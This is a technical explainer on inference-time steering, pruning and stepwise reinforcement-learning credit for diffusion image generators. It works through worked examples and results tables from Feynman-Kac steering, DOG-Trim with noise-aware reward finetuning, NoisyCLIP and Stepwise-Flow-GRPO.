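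Here v_t is the variance of the finished image that remains at noise level t. The correction is exact if the images have the same variance in every direction, and it needs no extra samples. For real images, the user has to hand-tune the variance from which v_t is computed. On FLUX.1-dev with ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out the brush in a picture of an archaeologist brushing talismans, while the weakened version included it. The evidence on real images consists mostly of such examples.

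Weakening the guidance doesn't help if good and bad images form separate groups and the reward is constant within each, because the reward's gradient is then zero almost everywhere. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that with two equally likely groups, guidance reaches the better one only half the time, whatever the value of k. Running n complete samples and keeping the best raises the chance to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94% with four samples.

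## Resampling candidates by provisional scores (Feynman-Kac steering)

Unlike guidance, selection needs no gradient, but finishing every candidate uses as much computation on poor ones as on good ones. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) proposes Feynman-Kac steering, which selects candidates during sampling. At a few steps, it scores the candidates' one-step estimates, replaces poor candidates with copies of promising ones, and continues sampling. Statisticians call this kind of procedure sequential Monte Carlo and call the candidates particles.

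The sampler has to add fresh noise as it runs, because a deterministic sampler would turn all copies of a candidate into the same image. Flow-matching samplers normally add no noise, so *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (Mark, Galustian and colleagues, 2025) injects it and corrects the velocity to keep the distribution of states at each noise level the same.

### The target and the potentials

The method aims to draw images from a reweighted version of what the generator already makes:

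p_target(x0) = p(x0) · exp(λ r(x0)) / Z

Here p(x0) is the generator's own distribution, r is the reward, λ sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two images are equally likely under the generator and one scores a point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1 and 22,000 times as likely at λ = 10. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, give the usual justification that this distribution has the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty, weighted by 1/λ, for moving away from p(x0).

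The simplest approximation is to finish k images and draw from them with probabilities proportional to exp(λ r(x0)). Feynman-Kac steering splits this weight into factors, called potentials, and applies one at each stop. Their product over a candidate's whole history must equal the full weight:

G_T · … · G_1 · G_0 = exp(λ r(x0))

Each stop then has four steps:

1. Compute each candidate's one-step estimate and score it.
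2. Turn the scores into potentials.
3. Draw k new candidates from the old ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the potentials.
4. Continue each one with its own fresh noise. Gradient guidance can also move the candidates here, provided the weights correct for it.

### One round with four candidates

Suppose four candidates reach their first stop with the scores below, and the potential is exp(λ · score).

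| Candidate | Early score | Weight, λ = 2 | Chance per draw, λ = 2 | Expected copies, λ = 2 | Expected copies, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6.05 | 53.0% | 2.12 | 3.81 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.32 | 29.1% | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.49 | 13.1% | 0.52 | under 0.01 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.55 | 4.8% | 0.19 | under 0.01 |

At λ = 2, a typical draw might contain two copies of A, one of B and one of C. At λ = 10, the value used in the published image experiments, all four candidates are copies of A in 82% of draws.

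Now suppose the early scores were badly wrong, and A's finished image would score only 0.3 while D's would score 1.5. At the last stop, the potential exp(λ(final score − early score)) corrects for this. At λ = 2, it is 0.30 for a copy of A and 36.6 for a copy of D. Multiplying by the expected copies gives 0.64 for A and 7.0 for D, a ratio of 11. This matches the target ratio, exp(2 × (1.5 − 0.3)), because the early scores cancel out.

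The method's main theoretical guarantee is that the candidates' distribution converges to the target as their number grows, provided the potentials meet the product condition and the last one uses the true final reward. Bad early scores waste candidates but don't change the target. An exponential weight is never zero, so with enough candidates, some of every kind survive to the last stop. If there had been 1,000 candidates, a quarter of them like D, about 48 copies of that kind would have survived the round.

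With only four candidates, the early round leaves no copy of D 82% of the time, and no later weight can bring it back. Steering can therefore pick D at most 18% of the time. If B and C keep their early scores to the end, drawing from all four finished images by their final weights would pick D 75% of the time, so steering is worse than finishing everything in this example.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen et al., 2025) and *VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee et al., 2026) describe the guarantee as requiring both exact early scores and infinitely many candidates. The product condition makes exact scores unnecessary in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With few candidates, though, the papers' description is closer to what a user will experience.

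Some of the loss comes from making the four draws independently, which gives the number of copies of A a standard deviation of about 1. Shekhar and colleagues use systematic resampling, which takes evenly spaced draws from one random starting point and so guarantees A two or three copies. It does little for D, which still disappears in 81% of rounds. They also changed how the weights carry over from stop to stop. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the full method lowered FID against real images of the requested class from 0.241 to 0.132.

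Resampling is also limited to copying what the candidates already contain. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that if high-reward images are rare, a handful of random starting points may include none that lead to one. According to Goyal and colleagues, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the generator's distribution and the target.

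### Which potentials meet the condition

Singhal and colleagues define three potentials. In the table, r_t is the early score at step t and r_T is the score at the pure-noise start. The last column shows how strongly four intermediate stops together favour a candidate that scores r at each one. It assumes a starting score of zero and ignores scores at all other steps.

| Potential | Before the last stop | At the last stop | Combined weight after four stops |
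|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | exp(λ(r_t − r_{t+1})), with G_T = 1 | Same formula, with the true reward | exp(λr) |
| Maximum | exp(λ · highest score so far) | exp(λ r(x0)) divided by all earlier potentials | exp(4λr) |
| Sum | exp(λ · sum of scores so far) | exp(λ r(x0)) divided by all earlier potentials | exp(10λr) |

The maximum and the sum meet the condition exactly because the division at the last stop cancels the weights from all earlier stops. Without this division, the target distribution would be much more extreme.

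The difference potential almost meets the condition. Its factors multiply to exp(λ r(x0)) · exp(−λ r_T), so the condition holds only if the starting score r_T is set to zero, as Mark and colleagues do at the start of their algorithm. Otherwise, the extra factor should still do little harm if the sampler adds plenty of fresh noise, because the starting noise then has almost no influence on the finished image.

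Hartman, Wallin and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering*, list the same corrections but describe only the difference potential as exact and call the maximum and the sum heuristic. By the printed formulas, the maximum and the sum are exact and the difference is not. Their description would fit an implementation that omitted the final division.

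With few candidates, the division has limited effect because it can only reweight the survivors, so the maximum potential works much like the difference potential with a larger λ. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (2026) uses the maximum because candidates keep credit for good scores at earlier stops, which makes the method more tolerant of noisy estimates. However, candidates also keep credit for mistakenly high early scores.

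### Most of the gain comes from having four images

Singhal and colleagues steered four versions of Stable Diffusion with ImageReward, using four candidates, λ = 10 and the maximum potential. The sampler took 100 steps and resampled with 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 steps left. They kept the image with the highest reward from each run. That image is not a random draw from the target, so the limit guarantee would not apply to these results even with many more candidates.

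| Generator | GenEval: one image | GenEval: best of 4 | GenEval: steered | ImageReward: one image | ImageReward: best of 4 | ImageReward: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.234 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.187 | 0.737 | 0.898 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.372 | 0.888 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.871 | 1.236 | 1.298 |

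Steering had the highest GenEval scores throughout, but choosing the best of four independent images achieved 77% to 97% of the same gain. On HPS, a reward model not used for selection, steering beat best-of-four with three generators and scored slightly lower with SD 1.5.

Steering doesn't save computation at a fixed number of candidates, because a copy of another candidate replaces each one dropped, and the full number run to the end. On one GPU, steering with four candidates took 3% to 12% longer than generating four independent images. In the paper's headline comparison, SD 2.1 with steering beats a single image from the much larger SDXL in less time (9.1 seconds against 11.5), but the 9.1-second run required two GPUs. On one GPU, steering took 17.4 seconds, while choosing the best of four independent SD 2.1 images took 15.6 seconds and also beat the single SDXL image.

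Moving the intermediate stops to the noisy part of the run, with 90 to 70 steps left, raised the average ImageReward score of the four SD 1.4 images from 0.234 to 0.506. But the best of them scored 0.783, against 0.800 for the best of four independent images. For SDXL, the corresponding best scores were 1.186 and 1.236. Early resampling made the candidates better on average but more alike, so it didn't help someone who keeps only the best image. Hartman and colleagues likewise got higher final rewards for proteins when they delayed steering until after the noisiest steps.

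At λ = 10, the diversity of the four images, measured by the distance between their CLIP features, fell from 0.348 to 0.091. A λ of 1, with the original stops, preserved more diversity, but its best SD 1.4 image was also slightly worse than best-of-four, at 0.763.

The team also compared the potentials by the average GenEval score of all candidates, using four generators and either four or eight candidates. The maximum came first in all eight comparisons, and the sum came last in seven. With SD 2.1 and four candidates, the maximum scored 0.616, the difference 0.578 and the sum 0.569. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the difference potential undervalues candidates that reach the highest possible score early, since they can't improve further. Stronger selection could also explain the maximum's lead, although the sum selects even more strongly and did worse. This may be because the sum counts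 the score from the noisiest stop again at every later stop.

### Better early scores and what they cost

As in exact guidance, the ideal early score averages exponentials of the reward. Jain and colleagues write it as (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r(x0)) | x_t], which is higher than the expected final reward when the outcome is uncertain. A candidate that will score 1 or −1 with equal chance has an expected reward of 0, but at λ = 10 its ideal score is 0.93, because the sampler can make several copies and keep those that turn out well.

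Singhal and colleagues consider three ways to approximate the ideal score. The one they used for Stable Diffusion, scoring x̂0, takes the least compute. In a two-dimensional test, Jain and colleagues compared the x̂0 score with the results of 1,000 completions from each noisy state. The x̂0 score had high bias and variance, and both generally increased with noise. Scoring a single full completion had the same problem.

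Averaging over several completions, with exp(r) inside the average, approaches the ideal but takes a lot of compute for images. With the stops above, finishing four images from each of four candidates at every intermediate stop would take 3,200 network calls on top of the run's own 400. Those 3,600 calls could instead generate 36 independent images. Singhal and colleagues tested averaging only on a text generator, which can draw many completions from the probabilities produced by one network call. They steered it toward toxic text, a rare outcome that developers may want to study. With eight candidates, increasing the sampled texts per score from 4 to 16 raised the toxic share from 53.4% to 64.7% according to the classifier used for steering, and from 48.3% to 51.7% according to a separate one.

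*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) avoids the extra calls when the reward is a weighted sum of features that the model denoises along with the image. A linear reward has no Jensen gap, so the denoised features give the expected reward directly.

A learned predictor needs training for each reward but runs quickly afterwards. For another text generator, the team fine-tuned the toxicity classifier on partly denoised versions of 52,000 texts, training a separate classifier for each of three noise ranges. With eight candidates, the learned predictor raised the share of toxic outputs from 25.0% to 39.0%. With four candidates, the share was 15.2% with the learned predictor, below the 25.0% for eight candidates without it, so doubling the candidates helped more than improving the score.

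The image test of a learned predictor used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average probability of the requested class rose from 0.59 to 0.88 with the difference potential and from 0.65 to 0.88 with the maximum. But the learned classifier also supplied gradients that moved the candidates between stops, so better resampling may account for only part of the improvement.

### More candidates and over-optimisation

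Reward hacking returns when steering uses much more compute. Jain and colleagues gave Feynman-Kac steering up to 100,000 network calls per prompt, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. It scored highest of the methods they compared, but they saw severe over-optimisation on every prompt. Their own method finishes images, passes the actual rewards back to the noisy states that led to them, and uses the improved estimates for the next attempt. Its aesthetic scores were lower, but its images matched the prompts better. It is harder to run in parallel, and Shekhar and colleagues found it about four times slower than their own resampling method on Stable Diffusion.

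For Stable Diffusion, Shekhar and colleagues dropped the limit guarantee and concentrated the copies on the highest-scoring candidate. Their method achieved up to 1.6 times the ImageReward score of Feynman-Kac steering at equal compute. They attribute the gain to noise in the early scores, and tested for it by finishing ten images from each of 40 candidates at several stops. Rewards for images from the same candidate had a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.20, while the candidates' average rewards ranged from −1.0 to −0.2. The test measures how much the final reward can still vary, not the error of scoring x̂0. Some candidates were already much more promising than others, so an accurate early score could have been used to tell them apart.

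## How often early scores discard the best image (DOG-Trim)

Feynman-Kac steering replaces each dropped candidate with a copy of a better one, while pruning drops candidates without replacing them. The baseline is best-of-N, which finishes N images from different starting noise and keeps the one with the highest score. Pruning saves computation by leaving some images unfinished, so it can start with many more candidates than best-of-N for the same total computation. However, it loses the best image if an early score ranks that image too low.

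Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured these ranking errors directly in *TTSnap*, and again in a revised version where they renamed the method DOG-Trim.

### Fifteen starts for the price of six images

DOG-Trim runs FLUX.1-dev with 35 steps. Every 7 steps, it scores the one-step estimate of each remaining candidate and drops the lower half.

Six complete images take 6 × 35 = 210 network calls. Pruning can use the same 210 calls to start with 15 candidates. If it halves the candidates between blocks of 7 steps, rounding up, the five blocks process 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1 candidates, which takes 7 × (15 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 210 calls.

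This count leaves out the scoring. By Yu and colleagues' figures, decoding and scoring one estimate on FLUX takes about 13% as much computation as a network call. The 29 early scores therefore take about three network calls' worth of computation more than scoring six finished images. On SDXL, which has a heavier decoder, one early score takes 84% as much computation as a full sampling step, so frequent scoring uses up much of the saving.

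Suppose the final scores for a prompt follow a bell curve. The best of 6 images is then on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 15 is 1.74 above. Perfect early scores would therefore raise the gain from selection by 37%. If the early scores were useless, pruning would leave a single random image and no gain, so pruning with poor enough scores can do worse than best-of-N.

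### Ranking errors at each stop

The DOG-Trim test used 100 prompts with 20 samples each and compared the samples' early and final rankings. Kendall's τ measures the agreement as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Identical rankings give 1, and random rankings average 0. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

Recall is the chance that the best finished image is among the candidates kept. The figures below average recall over cuts that keep between 10% and 90% of the candidates. Random choice would give 0.5. The last column comes from the earlier version of the work, which used 200 prompts, 80 samples per prompt, 20 sampling steps and ImageReward.

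| Steps completed | Steps left (of 35) | τ | Pairs in the right order | Recall of the best image | τ in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 0.258 | 63% | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| 40% | 21 | 0.521 | 76% | 0.863 | 0.513 |
| 60% | 14 | 0.693 | 85% | 0.944 | 0.709 |

The two tests agree closely from 40% onwards. At 20%, where DOG-Trim makes its first and largest cut, the early score gets more than a third of the pairs wrong.

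Recall is better than these pair errors suggest because many of the misordered pairs are near-ties in the middle of the ranking. The best image is often clearly better than the rest, and it only has to rank in the half that is kept.

The best image may have to survive several cuts. Multiplying the three recalls gives 0.58, so a candidate that faces all three cuts might be lost about four times in ten. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a candidate that scores well at one stop tends to score well at the next, and the recall when keeping exactly half is usually somewhat above the average over all the cuts.

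Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, measured how often the best image survives the cuts their method makes. The method starts with 8 candidates, keeps 4 after a quarter of the steps and 2 after half, and finishes both. This takes as many steps in total as generating four complete images. The image with the highest final ImageReward score survived the cut from 8 to 4 about 80% of the time, and the best image in a set of 4 survived the cut to 2 about 90% of the time. If the two cuts were independent, the best of the original 8 would survive both in about 72% of runs.

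Each cut still lowered the best ImageReward score by only about 0.01 points on average, except with the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5. If a fifth of the cuts discard the best image, an average loss of 0.01 means that the discarded image beats the best survivor by about 0.05 on average. For comparison, picking the best of four SDXL images instead of a random one gains 0.67. So pruning discards the best image fairly often, but usually keeps one that scores almost as high.

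These measurements compare images for the same prompt, as selection requires. A correlation across many prompts can be high simply because easy prompts score high at every stage and others score low throughout. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between early and final PickScore values over 1,000 prompts, rising to 0.84 one step later. If differences between prompts account for half the variation in scores, the correlation can reach 0.5 even when the early score orders the images for each prompt at random.

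Yu and colleagues' earlier test has a different weakness. They generated its images with NegToMe, a technique that makes the images for a prompt more varied. Varied images are easier to rank, and pruning improved results noticeably less without NegToMe. Ordinary samples from the same generator would probably give a lower τ.

### A preference for cartoons

The errors are also not random. Yu and colleagues found that early scores favour cartoonish images with sharp edges.

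This probably happens because such images look finished sooner. A flat patch of colour with a clean outline changes little between the one-step estimate and the final image. A photograph at the same stage still lacks skin texture, foliage and fine shadows, and an ordinary reward model gives it a lower score because of the blur. Photographs' scores therefore drop more than cartoons' do, and the ranking changes, as it did in the world with two images.

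Someone who asks for "a fox in the snow" and would have preferred a photograph may get a drawing, because pruning dropped the photographs before their detail appeared. This bias should matter less if the prompt specifies a style, since most candidates will then share it. Scoring more often at the beginning would make the bias worse.

### Training the reward model to forecast

Yu and colleagues' remedy is noise-aware reward finetuning (NARF). It teaches an existing reward model to look at an unfinished image and predict the score of the finished one:

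1. Generate 8 images for each of 5,000 prompts and save the decoded one-step estimate at each of the 20 steps.
2. Score each finished image with the original reward model.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the reward model so that its score for every saved estimate matches the final score, using squared error.
4. Begin with the estimates after 15 steps, train for one pass through the data, save the weights, and continue with the estimates after 14 steps, and so on down to the first.

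Each step gets its own set of weights. The original reward model supplies the targets, so no one has to label anything.

Training with squared error teaches the model to predict an average, as it does for the denoiser. NARF is therefore trained to predict the expected final reward, which is the average final score of all the images that could follow from such an estimate. To the extent that training succeeds, this removes both the Jensen gap and the distribution shift. It should also reduce the preference for cartoons, since the model can learn that a blurry photograph often becomes a final image that scores well.

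The table shows τ for ImageReward on FLUX.1-dev in the earlier test, with and without NARF.

| Steps completed (of 20) | Ordinary ImageReward | With NARF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| 6 | 0.370 | 0.544 |
| 8 | 0.513 | 0.629 |
| 12 | 0.709 | 0.742 |
| 15 | 0.811 | 0.810 |

After one step, even the fine-tuned model orders only 53% of pairs correctly. After 15 steps, fine-tuning makes no difference, so this kind of training can't fix the errors that remain. Fine-tuning helps between those points, roughly from a fifth of the way through the run to halfway, when dropping a candidate still saves a lot of computation. In DOG-Trim, NARF raised τ after 7 of 35 steps from 0.258 to 0.410, or from 63% to about 70% of pairs in the right order.

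The order of training matters most for the noisiest estimates. When the team instead fine-tuned the original reward model separately for each step, τ after 4 steps was 0.285. A single model that takes the current step as an input did about as well as NARF but had 601 million parameters instead of 445 million. More data would probably help further, because τ rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts doubled.

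Fine-tuning one reward model took two hours on four A100 GPUs. That presumably excludes the time spent generating the training images, which takes 5,000 × 8 × 20 = 800,000 network calls, the same number as 2,000 searches at the largest budget the team tested. The same images can be used to fine-tune several reward models, but a new generator probably needs new images, and the team did generate a new set for SDXL.

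### Earlier cuts and more candidates

Better early scores also make it worthwhile to discard candidates sooner. Yu and colleagues searched for the best pruning schedule with and without NARF, at budgets of up to 4,000 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt, enough for 20 complete FLUX images. The best schedule without NARF first discarded candidates after 7 of 20 steps and kept 60% of them, while the best schedule with NARF did so after 5 steps and kept 40%. Based on their compute figures, these schedules can start with about 29 and 50 candidates respectively.

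The table below gives the average score of the selected image at this largest budget. In each row, the same reward model selects the image and scores it.

| Reward model | One random image | Best-of-N | Pruning | Pruning with NARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.905 | 1.501 | 1.525 | 1.566 |
| PickScore | 0.2139 | 0.2234 | 0.2238 | 0.2248 |
| HPSv2 | 0.2803 | 0.2934 | 0.2939 | 0.2952 |

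Pruning with an ordinary reward model gains very little over best-of-N here, even though it tries 50% more candidates. NARF makes the gain larger but still modest. The saving in computation is more impressive, since pruning with NARF reached an ImageReward score of 1.504 with half the budget, matching best-of-N with the full budget.

Yu and colleagues report an overall improvement of over 16%. They added up each method's gain in reward over its starting point across all the budgets they tested, then compared the totals, so the figure does not mean that any image scored 16% higher.

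On SDXL, the corresponding improvements were between 2% and 7%. Early scores ranked SDXL's candidates less reliably, with τ about 0.15 lower at each step, and its heavier decoder and less varied images also reduced the benefit.

In the DOG-Trim experiments, pruning beat earlier search methods even without NARF. Adding NARF raised ImageReward from 1.582 to 1.820, a much larger gain than in the table above, but barely changed HPSv2.1 and PickScore. A large rise in the score from only one of three reward models is weak evidence that people would prefer the images.

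The equal-compute comparison has the same limitation, because the same reward model both selects and scores the images. A method that examines 50 candidates instead of 20 will find higher scores even if the gain comes entirely from the reward model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues argue that limiting the number of candidates, or adding up the rankings from several reward models, controls this risk. When they combined all three reward models, pruning with NARF still beat best-of-N on each model's score, but all three had again been used in the selection.

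### Asking people instead

Guimarães and Perona gave each method as much computation as it takes to generate four complete images. Each method selected images with an ordinary ImageReward model trained on clean images. The results were then checked by GenEval's object detector and by 249 people, neither of which had any part in the selection. The people judged whether each image matched its prompt, with three people per image and the majority deciding.

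| Generator | Method | GenEval | People: image matches prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | One image | 0.434 | 43.1% |
| SD 1.5 | Best of 4 | 0.542 | 59.4% |
| SD 1.5 | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.531 | 56.9% |
| SD 1.5 | Pruning from 8 | 0.574 | 62.4% |
| SDXL | One image | 0.529 | 53.1% |
| SDXL | Best of 4 | 0.629 | 68.2% |
| SDXL | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.627 | 67.6% |
| SDXL | Pruning from 8 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
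| SD 3.5 Large | One image | 0.713 | 78.7% |
| SD 3.5 Large | Best of 4 | 0.747 | 83.1% |
| SD 3.5 Large | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.742 | 83.7% |
| SD 3.5 Large | Pruning from 8 | 0.747 | 84.1% |

Pruning scored highest with human judges on all three generators, beating best-of-four by 3.0, 3.1 and 1.0 percentage points. With 553 images per method, the standard error of each difference is 2 to 3 points, ignoring that the methods used the same prompts, so none of the three leads is convincing alone. But pruning led on all three generators, and it also scored higher on GenEval for two of them and tied on the third, so it probably has a small real advantage. Most of the improvement over a single image still comes from having several to choose from.

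Feynman-Kac steering scored lower than best-of-four on GenEval with every generator, although its developers had found that it scored slightly higher. On SD 3.5, this may be partly because steering needs fresh noise, which can degrade a flow-matching model's images, while pruning uses only the noise each candidate started with. The closest rival on GenEval was a variant of steering that resamples less randomly and selects more gently at first. It scored 0.564, 0.636 and 0.747, but the human study did not include it.

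"Equal compute" here means equal network calls. On one GPU, pruning took 13% longer than best-of-four with SD 1.5, 10% longer with SDXL and 5% longer with SD 3.5, because of the extra decoding and scoring. It also needs more memory at the start, when eight candidates run at once.

The GenEval prompts also favour pruning, because they test content and layout, which the early steps largely settle. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for qualities that depend on fine detail, such as general attractiveness. The HPSv2 results on SDXL were consistent with this, since several other search methods scored higher than pruning.

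### Half the steps, half the gain (NoisyCLIP)

*Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (Ramos, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents NoisyCLIP, a scorer trained on the noisy states themselves rather than on one-step estimates as in NARF. A simple linear formula turns each noisy SDXL latent into a rough colour image, and CLIP's image encoder learns to match that image to the right prompt while the text encoder stays fixed. The training set was 50,000 latents from the middle of 50-step runs. Unlike NARF, NoisyCLIP does not learn to predict a final score, and it measures only whether the picture fits the prompt.

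In the main test, the sampler started six images, kept one after 20 steps and finished it. This takes 6 × 20 + 30 = 150 steps instead of the 300 needed to finish all six. The final images were scored with VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image shows what the prompt describes. The selected images scored about 2% lower than those chosen with ordinary CLIP from six finished images.

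Ramos and colleagues describe this as halving the computation while keeping 98% of the performance. Even a randomly chosen image gets most of that performance, so the relevant measure is how much of the gain from selection remains. This can be calculated from their best-of-10 results, in which the early choices used latents from steps 21 to 30.

| Type of prompt | Average image | CLIP, early | NoisyCLIP, early | CLIP, finished images | Share of the gain NoisyCLIP keeps |
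|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 53% |
| Spatial relations | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.837 | 49% |
| Parts of objects | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.820 | 0.842 | 52% |
| Counting | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.738 | 0.755 | 55% |
| Negation | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.536 | None |

NoisyCLIP keeps about half the gain for most of these prompts, while ordinary CLIP applied at the same stage keeps from none to a fifth of it. For prompts with a negation, such as "a shelf without books", NoisyCLIP's choices were slightly worse than random. CLIP handles negation poorly even on finished images, and training on noisy latents did not help.

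People also preferred NoisyCLIP's choices to CLIP's when both scorers selected after 20 steps. In a blind test with 100 pairs of images, people chose NoisyCLIP's image in 61.3% of the comparisons that were not ties. The sample is small, but this is direct evidence that training on noisy inputs improves early selection. The test did not compare NoisyCLIP's early choices with CLIP's choices from finished images, so it does not show whether people would notice the half of the gain that was lost.

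NoisyCLIP also worked on generators it was not trained on. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, it selected images that scored about 2% higher than ordinary CLIP's selections, and it used 57% fewer denoising steps than finishing every candidate. The latents of these two generators are too compressed for the linear formula, so NoisyCLIP needed each generator's full decoder.

### Reading the generator's own activations

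*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) scores unfinished images using the generator's internal activations instead of an image. These activations show the layout of a picture while the latent is still mostly noise. A small network attached to them, called a probe, learns to rank images as a chosen reward model would rank them when finished. Starting five candidates and keeping only the top-ranked one after 20% of the steps takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 36% of the computation for finishing all five.

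The probe's reported accuracy is far higher than any found in the tests of one-step estimates. After 20% of the steps, the rank correlation between its predictions and the final ImageReward scores was 0.99 on all four generators, up from about 0.7 after 10%. Selecting with the probe raised Stable Diffusion 2's average ImageReward score from 0.49 to 1.59.

That gain is hard to explain by selection among five images. In the Feynman-Kac experiments, keeping the best of four finished images from the closely related SD 2.1 gained only 0.52, and a fifth image should add less than 0.1. Guo and colleagues used different prompts, which may produce more varied images. But no early score can do better than choosing the best of the five after finishing them all, so the gain should be compared directly with that upper limit.

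## Giving each denoising step its own reward (Stepwise-Flow-GRPO)

Pruning uses early scores to decide which images to finish. A training method can also use them to work out which denoising steps improved the image. Reinforcement learning for image generators usually gives every step the same credit, based on the finished image.

### One score for the whole run

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions. In an image generator, each denoising step counts as an action that leads from one noisy state to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied this idea to flow-matching generators, using a method first developed for language models. One update works as follows:

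1. Generate a group of images for the same prompt, adding fresh noise at each step.
2. Score each finished image.
3. Convert each score r_i into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Make every step of a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Training needs the fresh noise because a deterministic sampler has only one possible next state, so there is no probability to raise or lower. With noise, the network sets the centre of a Gaussian from which the next state is sampled. Training moves the centre toward the sampled state or away from it. A clipping rule limits how far one update can change a step's probability, and a KL penalty keeps the generator close to the original model.

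The method needs no gradient from the reward, so the reward can come from object detectors or text recognition. With such rewards, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, and its accuracy at writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Using 10 sampling steps instead of 40 during training made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

### A bad step in a good run

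Suppose two runs start from the same noise and take three steps each. For every point in each run, the table shows the score of the image the run is heading for.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Run B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second step of run A might have turned a red car blue before the third step corrected it. Flow-GRPO uses only the final scores of 0.9 and 0.7, which give advantages of +1 and −1. It therefore makes all three steps of run A more likely, including the mistake, and all three steps of run B less likely, including the two that helped.

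These errors cancel out over many runs. If runs with the mistake have lower final scores on average than runs without it, the mistake receives less credit and becomes rarer. Uniform credit therefore adds considerable noise but no systematic error. If ten steps contribute equally and independently to the final score, each accounts for a tenth of the score's variance, and the other nine tenths are noise when judging that step.

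### Crediting the gain

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, propose Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, which estimates the finished image at every step and scores the estimate. With r_t as the score when t steps are left, the step from x_t to x_{t−1} gets credit for the gain:

g_t = r_{t−1} − r_t

The method then takes each gain, subtracts the average gain across all runs and steps in the group, and divides by the standard deviation of those gains. In the example, the average gain is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.26.

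| Step | Flow-GRPO | Gain | Stepwise-Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, step 1 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.38 |
| Run A, step 2 | +1 | −0.2 | −1.51 |
| Run A, step 3 | +1 | +0.6 | +1.51 |
| Run B, step 1 | −1 | +0.4 | +0.76 |
| Run B, step 2 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.38 |
| Run B, step 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.76 |

The mistake now gets the lowest value. The second step of run B raised the score by 0.1 but still gets a negative value, because its gain was below average. So steps that raise the score are not always positively reinforced, although Savani and colleagues describe them that way.

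A run's gains add up to its final score minus its starting score. All runs in a group start from the same noise, so the run with the best finished image also has the largest total gain. However, each step gets credit only for its own gain, not for later gains it made possible. This would not matter if every early score equalled the expected final reward, which already includes those later gains. Each gain would then be exactly the change in expected reward that the step caused. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO therefore removes the noise of uniform credit but becomes vulnerable to errors in the early scores.

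Some of those errors are harmless. If every run gains 0.3 at a certain step because blur disappears, the bonus is the same for every move and cancels out on average. The errors matter when runs lose their blur at different speeds, so the preference for cartoonish pictures could return here as extra credit for the steps that lead to them.

Savani and colleagues also tried giving each step a share of later gains, discounted by 5% per step, but this brought no significant improvement.

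### Five short steps instead of one jump

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO replaces the one-step estimate with a short deterministic run so that the reward model scores a sharper image. The run starts from x_t and removes the remaining noise in five equal substeps, calling the network at each one.

In the example where the only images are +1 and −1, the one-step estimate from the noisy state 0.354 is 0.46, which is neither image. Using two or five substeps instead gives 1.00. Under the reward x², this raises the early score from 0.21 to the correct value of 1.

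But the result is no longer an average over the possible images. Under the reward x, the expected final reward at this state is 0.46, because the fresh noise could still send the run to −1. The one-step estimate correctly gives 0.46, while the five-substep estimate gives 1.00. The extra substeps therefore replace a blurry average with a single sharp guess, which suits a reward model trained on sharp images but leaves out the remaining uncertainty.

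They also raise the number of network calls in a training run from 10 to 60. The run has 10 steps, and five substeps from each of the 10 noisy states add 50 calls. The first substep from each state needs a network output that the sampler has already computed, so reusing it would reduce the extra calls to 40.

It is unclear whether five substeps are necessary. The paper's main text describes scores from one to three substeps as noisy and harmful to training, but in the appendix's comparison of two, five and eight substeps, learning speed and final reward were about the same. Using two substeps would cut the extra calls from 50 to 20.

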